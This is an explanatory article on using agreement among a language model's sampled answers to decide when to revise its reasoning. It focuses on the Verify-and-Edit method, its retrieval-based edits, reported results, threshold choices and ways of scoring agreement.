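# Answer consistency across sampled reasoning paths as a trigger for revising a model's reasoning

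## What is decided when sampled answers disagree

A language model may give different answers when asked the same question several times. Answer consistency is the degree to which these answers match. A system can use it as a trigger for revision by accepting the most common answer if enough of them match, and otherwise revising the reasoning and answering again. This check needs no answer key and no second model to judge the first. *Verify-and-Edit* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first full procedure of this kind, for factual questions that take several steps to answer.

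### Why a model gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token at random, which is called sampling. The scores depend on the tokens already written, so a different pick early on can lead to a different final answer.

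Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before computing probabilities, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between scores and a value above 1 narrows them. *GenAI and GraphRAG*, teaching material from the database company Neo4j, gives an example with three candidate words. Their probabilities are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% at temperature 1, and 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% at 0.5. At 2 they are 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, with the words still in the same order.

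Even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, the same prompt often produces different texts. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 requests to a Qwen3 model at temperature 0, all asking about the physicist Richard Feynman. They produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The texts differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size varies with the load. The batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects the rounding. Once the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

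Such rounding differences matter most for models that reason at length. In these models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. Rounding differences are still a poor substitute for sampling. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, describes the variation left at temperature 0 as limited to the few items on which a model gives two options almost equal probability, whereas sampling can change the answer wherever the model is not fully certain.

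Many current reasoning models do not let the user choose a temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested models on a graduate economics exam, quotes Microsoft's documentation, which lists temperature as unsupported for hosted reasoning models, and DeepSeek's, which says the setting has no effect on DeepSeek's reasoning models. A developer can still ask such a model the same question several times, but the answers will vary only as much as the provider's settings allow.

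### Rationales and voting

A model's rationale, or chain of thought, is the reasoning it writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers usually obtained one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. Current reasoning models write one without being asked, but the user may see only a summary or nothing, which limits what an outside system can edit. A sampled path is one rationale and its answer, drawn at random from the model.

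*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the vote that the trigger builds on. The method samples several reasoning paths for a question and returns the most common final answer. The rationales play no part in the count. In one example, the problem is to find the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The model's most likely path subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled paths reached the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

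Voting over 40 paths per question raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The gain came from pooling the paths, since a single sampled path can be worse than the most likely one. On the math set AQuA, the smaller model UL2-20B scored 23.6% with its most likely path, 19.7% with one sampled path and 25.3% with a vote over ten. Weighting each vote by the path's length-adjusted probability did not help PaLM on GSM8K (74.1%), because the model gave its paths about the same probability.

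In the same work, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K was highly correlated with agreement, the share of sampled paths that gave the most common answer. If that answer appears *k* times among *n* paths, agreement is *k*/*n*. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Agreement is easy to compute for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but for free text, someone first has to decide when two answers count as the same.

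### Picking an answer or changing the reasoning

A vote can only return an answer that some path already gave, so if every path is wrong, the result is wrong under any counting rule. Revision can produce an answer that no sample contained. The system corrects a step in a rationale or rewrites the whole rationale, often using facts from outside the model, and then has the model answer again. The new answer may fix an error or replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

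In *Towards A Unified View of Answer Calibration for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish methods that take a consensus over several paths from methods that edit a single path. A consistency trigger needs both, because it uses several paths to decide whether to edit one.

Revision is only one of the things a system can do when the samples disagree:

- It can accept the plurality answer anyway, which is ordinary self-consistency voting and adds no cost.
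- It can draw more samples, in case the split was an accident of a small number of draws. More samples give a better estimate of which answer the model favours, but they add no new facts. Adaptive-consistency, a method that Deng and colleagues mention, varies the number of samples to save cost.
- It can revise the reasoning.
- It can pass the question to another model. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) does this after three runs of Google's Gemini. A plain vote over the three runs scored 77.38, below the 78.54 of a single ordinary call, because the runs tended to share the same misreadings of the video.
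- It can abstain, and return no answer or refer the question to a person. This makes sense where a wrong answer costs more than a missing one.

### The assumption that errors scatter

All of these responses except accepting the plurality anyway treat disagreement as a sign of likely error. The reasoning is that there are many ways to go wrong, and they lead to different answers, while correct paths all reach the same answer even when their steps differ.

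Voting only needs the right answer to be more likely than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, points out that a model that reaches the right answer only 30% of the time can still win the vote if its wrong answers are diverse. If the other 70% is split evenly among seven wrong answers, each gets 10%, and the right answer wins given enough samples. But if one wrong answer takes 40%, more samples make that answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on hard science questions.

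The trigger is useful only if agreement is higher on questions where the plurality answer is right than on questions where it is wrong, by enough that a threshold can separate them. Voting does not require this. In the favourable case above, the vote returns the right answer with only around 30% agreement, but a system that requires a majority would send that answer to revision.

Nothing in the way language models produce text guarantees that wrong answers will agree with each other less often than right ones. Wang and colleagues proposed this as a hypothesis, and their GSM8K result supports it, as does Zhao and colleagues' finding that most wrong answers on a set of factual questions had low agreement. But Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched a reasoning mode on and off without changing the model's weights, and found that two independently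 drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on, in all ten comparisons. The hypothesis therefore needs testing for each model and kind of question, and a result from 2022 is weak evidence that it holds for a reasoning model today.

### One question, five samples

Zhao and colleagues use the question "Who is the spouse of the US president born on 4 August 1961?" The president is Barack Obama and the answer is Michelle Obama, but a model may misremember the birth date and start its rationale from John Kennedy. A system might sample five reasoning paths and accept an answer if at least three agree on it.

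The trigger depends only on how many paths give each answer. Suppose four paths answer Michelle Obama, which is correct, and one answers Jacqueline Kennedy. Agreement is 4/5, which clears the threshold, so the system accepts Michelle Obama without looking anything up. If four paths answered Jacqueline Kennedy and one answered Michelle Obama, agreement would still be 4/5, and the system would accept the wrong answer.

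Suppose the split is 2-2-1: two paths for Michelle Obama, two for Jacqueline Kennedy and one for Hillary Clinton. No answer has a plurality, so the system needs a rule for ties, but whichever of the tied answers it picks, agreement is 2/5 and the question goes to revision. The system might then search for the president born on that date, put Obama into the rationale and have the model answer again. This corrects an error if the system had picked Jacqueline Kennedy, but is unnecessary if it had already picked Michelle Obama. If the search returned the wrong president, revision could turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

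Revision could also have helped if the five paths had split among Jacqueline Kennedy, Hillary Clinton and Laura Bush. All three names are wrong, so a vote could not have returned the right one, but a successful search could have found it.

### The four outcomes

The outcome for each question depends on whether the answer was correct before any revision and whether agreement reached the threshold. The system measures only agreement, so an evaluator needs questions with known answers to fill in the table below.

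| Answer before revision | Agreement reaches the threshold: system accepts | Agreement falls short: system revises |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct answer kept | Unnecessary edit; a harmful edit if the new answer is wrong |
| Wrong | Missed error | Chance of repair; the new answer may still be wrong |

The trigger can fail in two ways. An *unnecessary edit* is a revision of an answer that was already correct, whether or not the answer changes. It always uses extra computation, and it becomes a *harmful edit* if it turns the correct answer into a wrong one. A *missed error* is a wrong answer that the system accepts because agreement reached the threshold. In the extreme case, a self-consistent error, every sample gives the same wrong answer, so no threshold can detect it.

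Two further quantities describe the revision step. The *repair rate* is the share of wrong answers that become correct when the system revises them. The *damage rate* is the share of correct answers that become wrong when the system revises them. If the trigger sends *W* wrong answers and *C* correct ones to revision, the number of correct answers changes by

repair rate × *W* − damage rate × *C*.

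In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, the plurality answer is right on 70. The trigger sends 40 answers to revision, 20 right and 20 wrong, so the system accepts 50 correct answers and misses 10 errors. If revision corrects 30% of the wrong answers it receives and spoils 10% of the right ones, it fixes six and spoils two, raising the total correct to 74. The other 18 right answers stay right, and revising them only uses extra computation. If revision instead corrects 10% of the wrong answers and spoils 15% of the right ones, it fixes two and spoils three. The total then falls to 69, one fewer than if the system had accepted every plurality answer.

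The damage rate in this calculation must be measured on the correct answers that the trigger sends to revision, which are those where the samples disagreed. Revision may be more likely to replace a correct answer when the model was already close to giving a different one. A damage rate measured over all correct answers, most of which the trigger would never send to revision, could therefore make revision look safer than it is.

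## The first full procedure: Verify-and-Edit

Verify-and-Edit is for questions that a language model gets wrong because it recalls a fact incorrectly. When the sampled answers disagree, the system looks up the facts behind each sentence of a rationale and rewrites the sentences to match what it finds. An earlier method, ReAct, had already used disagreement to decide when to look up facts, but it started over instead of editing the rationale.

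### The fallback rule in ReAct

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had a model alternate between writing a thought and taking an action, such as searching Wikipedia. The model read the result of each action before writing its next thought. They tested this with PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, where the task is to decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it.

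In a sample of failures on HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought, and useless search results caused another 23% of ReAct's.

They therefore combined the two methods. The system samples 21 reasoning paths at temperature 0.7 and counts the votes for each answer. If the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes (ten or fewer), the system discards the paths and uses ReAct instead. On HotpotQA, this raised exact match, the share of answers that match the reference word for word, from 33.4% to 34.2%. On Fever, accuracy rose from 60.4% to 64.6%.

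The gain on HotpotQA is small, but ReAct alone scored only 27.4% on that set, six points below the vote. A method that is worse than voting overall can still help on the questions where the samples disagree. The reverse order, starting with ReAct and falling back on the vote when ReAct ran out of steps, did better on HotpotQA (35.1%) but worse on Fever (62.0%).

### From five paths to a new answer

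Zhao and colleagues kept the voting rule and changed what happens after it:

1. The system shows the model a few worked examples and samples five reasoning paths at temperature 0.7. The rationales in the examples are two sentences long, and each sentence states one fact.
2. It finds the answer with the highest agreement score and compares the score with *n*/2 rounded up, which is 3 for five paths. If the score is at least 3, the system returns the answer.
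3. Otherwise it takes the rationale behind that answer. For each sentence, the model writes a verifying question, which asks for the fact that the sentence should supply.
4. A retrieval system searches for text that answers the verifying question.
5. The model answers the verifying question from the retrieved text, and this answer replaces the original sentence.
6. The model reads the original question with the rewritten rationale and gives a new final answer.

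This rule is the same as ReAct's when applied to votes, because votes are whole numbers and rounding *n*/2 up changes nothing. Both rules also accept an exact half, so a 2-2 split among four paths would count as agreement.

In the paper's main example, one sentence of the model's rationale is that the footballer John Nyskohus played for the Norwegian club Odd Greenland. If no answer has three votes, the model turns this sentence into the question "What team did John Nyskohus play for?" A search returns a passage saying that he played for Adelaide City. The model answers the question from that passage, and a sentence naming Adelaide City replaces the one about Odd Greenland. After doing the same for the other sentences, the system asks the original question again with the new rationale in the prompt.

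The verifying question does not mention Odd Greenland, so the doubtful claim cannot steer the search. The model sees the original question as well as the sentence so that it can write a verifying question that leaves the claim out. In the earlier example of the president born on 4 August 1961, the model should ask who was born on that date, because asking for John Kennedy's birthday would only bring up pages about Kennedy.

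An error can still carry over from one sentence to the next. In another example, the question is which show Chelsea Handler appeared on in January 2016 other than *Hello Ross*. The model's first sentence named Jimmy Fallon's *Tonight Show*, and its second described that show. The search corrected the show in the first sentence to *Chelsea Does*, but the second verifying question was still about Fallon. The new rationale therefore contained one useful sentence and one irrelevant one, though the model still picked the right show.

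*Chain-of-Knowledge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that shares four authors with Verify-and-Edit, argues that such leftovers often mislead the model. Its method corrects the first sentence before the model writes the second. On HotpotQA, the method scored 34.1% in this order and 31.2% when it edited all sentences independently.

In a third example, the question is which brand's comic character inspired a song on the 1977 album by the band Suicide. The model wrote that the song was based on the Marvel Comics character Spider-Man, and answered "Spider-Man". After a search corrected the character to Ghost Rider, the model answered "Marvel Comics", which is right. But the first rationale already contained the words "Marvel Comics", so a second attempt might have succeeded without any search. Zhao and colleagues did not test a version that answers again without new facts, so their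 results cannot separate the benefit of retrieval from that of a second attempt.

### Results with text-davinci-003

Zhao and colleagues used text-davinci-003, OpenAI's strongest available model at the time and far weaker than current ones. They tested it on Adversarial HotpotQA, which is HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added, on 2WikiMultihop, another set of multi-step questions, and on Fever. They gave the model only the question, so any supporting text had to come from retrieval.

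| Method | Adversarial HotpotQA, exact match | 2WikiMultihop, exact match | Fever, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 31.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Vote over five paths | 31.2% | 27.7% | 52.0% |
| Verify-and-Edit with Wikipedia | 35.7% | 33.1% | 53.6% |
| Verify-and-Edit with DrQA | 36.0% | 31.1% | 53.3% |
| Verify-and-Edit with Google | 37.7% | 33.6% | 53.9% |
| Verify-and-Edit with the dataset's own paragraphs | 56.8% | 37.2% | not tested |

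DrQA is a question-answering system from 2017, used here only to find passages. The dataset's own paragraphs contain the facts needed for each question, mixed with distracting text, so the last row shows what revision could achieve with nearly ideal retrieval. On Adversarial HotpotQA, better retrieval would have helped a great deal. On 2WikiMultihop, it added only 3.6 points over Google, so most of the remaining errors there had other causes, such as wrong answers that never went to revision.

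Verify-and-Edit beat voting by 4.5 to 6.5 points on Adversarial HotpotQA with open retrieval, 3.4 to 5.9 on 2WikiMultihop and 1.3 to 1.9 on Fever. Voting was slightly worse than a single chain of thought on the first two datasets, so the gains over a single chain were smaller, at 3.9 to 5.9 points on HotpotQA and 2.7 to 5.2 on 2WikiMultihop.

Zhao and colleagues describe their best gain on Adversarial HotpotQA as 3.8 times that of ReAct (6.5 points against 1.7). This ratio means little, because the ReAct results come from a different model and different questions. On Fever, the ReAct fallback gained more than Verify-and-Edit, 4.2 points against 1.9. Fever claims need fewer reasoning steps. They also have only three possible labels, so five paths usually produce a majority and the trigger seldom fires.

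The system revised its reasoning on about 40% of questions. Editing one Fever claim cost $0.014, compared with $0.017 for ReAct, but the system also has to sample five paths for every question, even when it makes no edits.

In a small human study, two doctoral students compared 50 pairs of rationales, each with one from voting and one from Verify-and-Edit with Google. They judged the Verify-and-Edit rationale more factually consistent in 53% of cases and the voting rationale in 17%, with 30% ties. They did not agree closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the system leaves 60% of rationales unchanged, at least 60% of pairs in a random sample should be identical, yet only 30% were judged ties. The 50 questions therefore probably came mostly from those the system had revised. If so, the study is some evidence that editing improves the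 facts in a rationale, but it does not show how often the final answer improves.

### How many errors the trigger missed

Zhao and colleagues report only the net change in accuracy, not how many answers the edits corrected and how many they made wrong. The 40% figure still allows a rough estimate of the errors the system missed. If it applies to Adversarial HotpotQA, the system accepted 60% of its answers there. Only 31.2% of the voted answers were right, so even if the system accepted every right answer, it also accepted wrong answers to at least 28.8% of the questions, or 42% of all the wrong answers.

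This is hard to reconcile with Verify-and-Edit, which reports that very few wrong answers had high agreement. One explanation is that the 40% is an average over several datasets or comes from a different dataset. Another is that exact match counts some correct answers as wrong. Yao and colleagues found that 28% of the chain-of-thought failures they inspected on HotpotQA were correct answers that did not match the reference wording. If the same share applied here, the minimum would fall to about 10% of questions.

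Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Agreement does this poorly when the model has learned a fact that is now out of date. In that case, *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that the trigger fired only 37% of the time.

### The choice of questions

The Adversarial HotpotQA questions came from *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022). Ye and Durrett ran an earlier model, text-davinci-001, on 1,000 questions with the supporting paragraphs in the prompt, then drew 125 that it answered correctly and 125 that it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues gave text-davinci-003 the questions without those paragraphs, which helps explain why it got only about a third of them right.

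Revision works better on a hard question set, because there are many wrong answers to repair and few right ones to spoil. Zhao and colleagues say that their method tends to gain more on harder questions. On a set where the model was already right 90% of the time, the same repair and damage rates could lower accuracy.

The Fever set has a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues ran a chain-of-thought prompt on 3,000 claims, then sampled 1,000 of them, balanced between right and wrong answers, so the 50.0% score for a single chain of thought results from how they chose the claims. For 2WikiMultihop, they drew 1,000 questions at random from 12,576, so that result is the best guide to how the method would do on a whole dataset. The gain there was respectable, at 34 to 59 questions in 1,000.

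The size of the HotpotQA set is also uncertain. With 250 questions, every score would be a multiple of 0.4%, but four of the seven scores for text-davinci-003 are not (31.8%, 35.7%, 37.7% and the 23.1% for answering without a rationale). All seven match whole numbers of questions out of 308, the size Li and colleagues list for their HotpotQA set. The experiment therefore probably used 308 questions, and it is unclear whether these had the same balance as the 250.

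On that assumption, the vote got 96 questions right, Verify-and-Edit with Wikipedia got 110, and Verify-and-Edit with Google got 116. The strength of the evidence from Wikipedia's net gain of 14 depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The gain would be strong evidence of a benefit if editing corrected 14 answers and spoiled none, but it could easily be chance if editing corrected 50 and spoiled 36. The six-question gap between Google and Wikipedia is too small to show that one source is better.

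Verify-and-Edit scored 56.8% with the dataset's own paragraphs, but the vote that scored 31.2% had no access to them, so most of the gain comes from having the facts. Ye and Durrett gave text-davinci-002 all the paragraphs for each question, and it answered 82.4% correctly. The comparison is rough because the model and prompts were different, and perhaps some of the questions too. But it suggests that when good evidence is available, showing it to the model on every question may work better than waiting for the samples to disagree.

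### The threshold test

Zhao and colleagues varied the threshold on Adversarial HotpotQA to find the best value. If the score is a count of votes, five paths allow only a few settings. At a threshold of 2, the system revises only when all five answers differ. At 3, it revises whenever no answer has a majority, and at 5, it revises whenever the vote is not unanimous.

Accuracy rose with the threshold up to a peak close to 3, then fell. Zhao and colleagues explain that the system mostly edits wrong answers when the threshold is below 3, but above 3 it mostly edits correct ones, and irrelevant retrieved text can then disrupt sound reasoning. They recommend a threshold of *n*/2, rounded up.

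The fall in accuracy is good evidence that revision can do harm, but the explanation is less certain. If the system accepted 60% of answers at a threshold of 3, and only 31.2% of all answers were right, then at most 52% of the accepted answers were right. Raising the threshold would therefore have sent about as many wrong answers as right ones to revision, or more. Accuracy could still fall if revision made right answers wrong more often than it corrected wrong ones, which is plausible because a wrong answer that most paths share may be hard to correct.

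The recommendation is also based on tests of one model on one dataset. These tests used the same questions as the main results, so the peak was not checked independently, and one percentage point is only about three questions. Zhao and colleagues also used a threshold of 3 on the other two datasets, but did not report results for other values there.

### What the agreement score measures

Zhao and colleagues describe the score inconsistently, so anyone reproducing the method has to decide how to compute it. They reject a simple vote count as too coarse, and say they instead add up the unnormalised probabilities of the paths that give an answer and compare the sum with 3 to mimic a majority vote. The unnormalised probability of a path is the product of its token probabilities.

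The sum of the five paths' probabilities would almost never reach 3. A path of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of about 0.015. Even if all five paths agreed, the sum would be about 0.07, and the system would revise its reasoning on every question instead of 40% of them.

Adjusting for length does not solve the problem. Each of these paths would then count as 0.9, and three agreeing paths would add up to 2.7, which is below the threshold, so in practice the system would require four paths to agree.

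Unnormalised probabilities are also a poor way to choose an answer. When Wang and colleagues used them to weight PaLM-540B's votes, accuracy on GSM8K was 59.9%, far below that of a plain vote.

In a figure caption, Zhao and colleagues give yet another rule, which sends answers with "lower-than-average consistency" to revision. A system would need a batch of questions to compute that average, and the same five answers could trigger revision in one batch but not in another.

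The original rule is most likely a plain vote count. Li and colleagues revise when less than half of the answers agree. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (Xu, Diao and colleagues, 2024), which combines Verify-and-Edit with a score based on the rationales, also treats the original rule as a vote count. Zhao and colleagues link to a code repository, where readers can check the rule before trying to reproduce their results.

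A vote count needs a rule for ties and a way to choose which rationale to edit, since several paths may share the plurality answer. The published pseudocode selects the reasoning and answer with the highest score, but this does not identify a single rationale if the score belongs to the answer. A builder could break ties and choose among rationales by path probability or at random, but should record the method used, since it determines what the system edits.

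### A rerun on a newer model

Li and colleagues reran Verify-and-Edit with gpt-3.5-turbo as a baseline for Chain-of-Knowledge. With six worked examples in the prompt, it scored 34.4% exact match on HotpotQA, compared with 33.4% for voting, a difference of about three questions out of 308. A single chain of thought also scored 34.4%. With three worked examples, the gain over voting was again one point, from 30.8% to 31.8%. On Fever, the gains were 0.7 and 1.0 points.

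The results on specialist subjects varied more. On medical exam questions, Verify-and-Edit raised accuracy from 60.3% to 67.8% with three worked examples, but only from 65.8% to 67.1% with six. The set had 146 questions, so the larger gain amounts to about 11 more correct answers. Accuracy fell from 42.7% to 39.9% on physics questions with three examples, and from 82.2% to 78.9% on biology questions with six. Verify-and-Edit beat the vote in the other eight of the ten comparisons.

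Li and colleagues were promoting a new method and had less reason to tune the old one, but four of them had helped create Verify-and-Edit, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood it. The drops in physics and biology show that revision can do more harm than good even when the trigger limits it to questions where the samples disagree.

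## Drawing samples and scoring their agreement

To measure agreement, a system samples several paths, extracts the answer from each and decides which answers match. Zhao and colleagues sampled five paths at temperature 0.7 and required three matching answers. With other settings, different questions would have gone to revision.

### How many paths to draw

Five votes give only a rough estimate of how often a model gives an answer. If it gives one answer 60% of the time, that answer gets fewer than three of five votes in about 32% of draws. At 80%, this happens in about 6% of draws. If the other answers all differ from one another, a rule that requires three matching votes out of five sends the question to revision in these draws. At 60%, two runs on the same question would then lead to different decisions about 43% of the time.

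The noise can also hide errors. A wrong answer that the model gives 40% of the time gets three or more votes in 32% of draws, and the system accepts it. Even five matching votes are weak evidence that the model is nearly certain, since an answer it gives only 55% of the time will get all five votes in one draw out of 20.

In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) asked a small Llama model 99 times who wrote the novel *Intensity*. It answered Stephen King 48 times (once spelled "Steven"), Dean Koontz, which is correct, 42 times, and something else nine times. No answer has a majority of the 99 votes, so the question would go to revision. A system that drew only five paths at these rates would accept King in 47% of draws, accept Koontz in 36% and revise in 17%.

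Sampling more paths reduces the noise in a vote share slowly. The standard error of the share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the model's true rate for the answer and *n* is the number of paths. For *p* = 60%, this is 22 percentage points with five paths and 11 with 20. The 60% answer falls short of a majority in 32% of draws with five paths and in 17% with 21, the number Yao and colleagues used. An answer that the model gives exactly half the time falls short in half of all draws for any odd number of paths.

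Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested how well agreement predicts correctness with different numbers of samples. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five samples, and the gains levelled off after 15 to 20. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. They also measured average quality over a dataset, so a builder who needs stable decisions on individual questions may want more than five samples.

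### Temperature

At a very low temperature, nearly all samples match whether the answer is right or wrong, so agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct. Samples drawn at a very high temperature may disagree even when the model can answer the question correctly.

Neo4j's example of three candidate words shows how much temperature can matter. If the final answer depended only on which word the model picked, a 3-of-5 rule would trigger revision in about 0.6% of draws at temperature 0.5, 11% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 2. Real answers depend on many tokens, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a threshold chosen at one temperature may not work at another.

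There is little evidence on which temperature is best for a trigger. Lyu and colleagues used 0.4 throughout, which they list as a limitation, and Marina and colleagues used 0.9. A builder can test two or three temperatures on questions with known answers and keep the temperature at which agreement best separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Reading the answers

A program usually finds the answer by looking for a fixed phrase such as "The answer is". Xu and colleagues found that this often fails when they built R2PE, a benchmark of about 38,000 cases. Each case has a question, five sampled paths from one model and a label for whether the plurality answer was right. The questions come from eight datasets, and the paths were generated by models from 2022 and 2023. Almost all the models sometimes ignored the requested format, so they had to find the phrases each model used instead, such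 as "Therefore" or "So".

For math problems without any such phrase, they took the last number in the response, which can also go wrong. In one problem, 240 boys make up 40% of a school's pupils, and the model has to find the number of girls. The correct answer is 360, but Gemini Pro ended its response by explaining that the total should be multiplied by "60% (or 0.6)", so the last number was 0.6.

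An answer that a program reads correctly may still not follow from the reasoning. *TrAC* (2026) describes a check for this, in which the system adds "The final answer is" to the finished reasoning and lets the model complete the sentence. In an illustrative example, the response gave the answer 8, but its reasoning led to 10, and the model wrote 10 when asked again. Such a mismatch is a reason for suspicion even if other paths also answered 8.

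### Deciding which answers match

The program should convert numerical answers to one format before counting them. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, treats "42", "42.0" and "forty-two" as the same answer and shows that this grouping can turn a wrong plurality into a correct one. Suppose five paths answer 43, 43, 42, 42.0 and forty-two. Without grouping, 43 wins with two votes and the system sends the question to revision. Grouping the last three answers gives 42 three votes, and the system accepts it.

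For multiple-choice questions, the program should convert "(B)", "B." and the full text of option B to the same letter. Agreement between samples can still be misleading if the model tends to pick an option because of its position in the list.

Free-text answers are harder to compare. One common test is mutual entailment, which treats two answers as the same if each follows from the other, given the question. "Michelle Obama" and "Barack Obama's wife, Michelle" pass this test. "1994" and "the 1990s" fail it, because the entailment runs only from the year to the decade. A second model usually runs this test. If it separates answers that mean the same thing, agreement falls and the system makes unnecessary edits, while merging answers that differ raises agreement and causes the system to miss errors.

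A system can also measure how similar the answers are without grouping them. In *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades*, Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith (2025) scored each answer by its average similarity to the others. The system returned the highest-scoring answer if its score was high enough, and otherwise passed the question to a larger model. The answers came from several small models instead of repeated samples from one.

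With 40% of the large model's computing budget, this method scored 84.3% on SQuAD, where the model reads a passage that contains the answer, compared with 82.7% for the large model alone. On TriviaQA, where the model answers factual questions from memory, it scored 75.0%, below both the large model (80.7%) and a method based on token probabilities (77.6%). Verify-and-Edit targets similar factual questions. Measuring agreement by similarity may work poorly on them, because two sentences that differ only in a name or date can look almost identical.

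### Responses without a usable answer

Some responses contain no answer that a program can read. If the system drops them, the agreement score rises even though no more responses agree. For example, if two of five responses are unreadable and the other three split 2-1, the leading answer has two of three votes when the system drops the unreadable responses, but two of five when it keeps them in the total. It is safer to keep them in the total without counting them as votes for any answer. The system should not treat unreadable responses as matching each other either, because three of five would then count as a majority.

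Xu and colleagues recorded an empty answer when a response to a yes/no question contained both "yes" and "no". On Fever, they recorded any response in the wrong format as "not enough info", which is a valid label, so formatting failures could look like agreement. They also left out 69 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems for gpt-3.5-turbo because most of the responses to them did not fit a recognised pattern. A deployed system cannot skip such questions, so leaving them out of an evaluation may make the trigger look better than it is.

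Refusals need their own rule because five refusals agree with each other but contain no answer to accept. On HotpotQA, gpt-3.5-turbo kept replying that it did not have enough information, and Xu and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4. If the system can look up facts, it makes sense to send these questions to revision.

### Vote share, margin and entropy

Once the system has grouped the answers, it can summarise the votes in several ways. Vote share is the agreement score defined earlier. Margin is the vote share minus the runner-up's share. Entropy measures how widely the votes spread over all the answers. If answer *i* has share *pᵢ*, entropy is −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, which is zero when all votes match.

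| Votes | Vote share | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3-2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| 2-2-1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.52 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 |

The measures can rank the same votes differently. Vote share is the same for a 3-2 split and a 3-1-1 split. The 3-1-1 split shows more agreement by margin, because the top answer leads by two votes instead of one, but less by entropy, because the votes are spread over more answers. Margin also gives 2-2-1 and 1-1-1-1-1 the same score, although in the first case two answers received four of the five votes.

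Lyu and colleagues compared vote share, margin and entropy using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a confidence score and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. Vote share did best for most open models and for OpenAI's Codex, while margin and entropy did slightly better for GPT-4 (0.114 and 0.116, compared with 0.119 for vote share) and GPT-3.5-turbo. Lyu and colleagues recommend margin as a default, but the differences are small enough that vote share is a reasonable place to start. The Brier score also rewards confidence values that match the actual chance of being right, whereas a trigger only needs right answers to score higher than wrong ones.

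Their version of entropy has a flaw that matters with few samples. They divide entropy by its maximum for the number of different answers that appeared, then subtract the result from 1. With five samples, this gives 0.03 for a 3-2 split and 0.04 for a 2-2-1 split, so the more scattered vote scores as slightly more consistent. When all five answers agree, the formula divides zero by zero. Entropy without the division avoids both problems.

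### Stopping early

A system that draws paths one at a time can stop once the remaining votes cannot change the decision to accept or revise. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it can accept an answer as soon as three paths match. It can also stop after four paths if all four answers differ, since no answer can then reach three votes. If the model gives one answer 80% of the time, the system draws about 3.6 paths on average instead of five.

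Stopping early loses some information, because three matching answers could have become a 5-0 or a 3-2 split after all five paths. A builder who wants to compare thresholds later should therefore draw all five. Drawing paths one at a time also takes longer than drawing them in parallel.

Other rules stop sampling before the outcome is certain. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes the rule behind adaptive-consistency. The rule uses only the vote counts of the top two answers, *v*₁ and *v*₂. It models the leader's true share of these votes with a Beta(*v*₁ + 1, *v*₂ + 1) distribution and stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half is high enough. Three matching votes give a probability of 93.75% and four give 96.9%, so a system that requires 95% stops after four. If one vote goes to another answer, the leader needs six votes.

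This rule finds the most common answer, but a trigger must also depend on whether that answer is common enough. Suppose one answer has six votes and eight others have one each. The rule stops with 96.5% confidence that the leader is the most common answer, although it has only 6 of the 14 votes (43%). A system that stops this way still has to check the vote share before accepting the answer.

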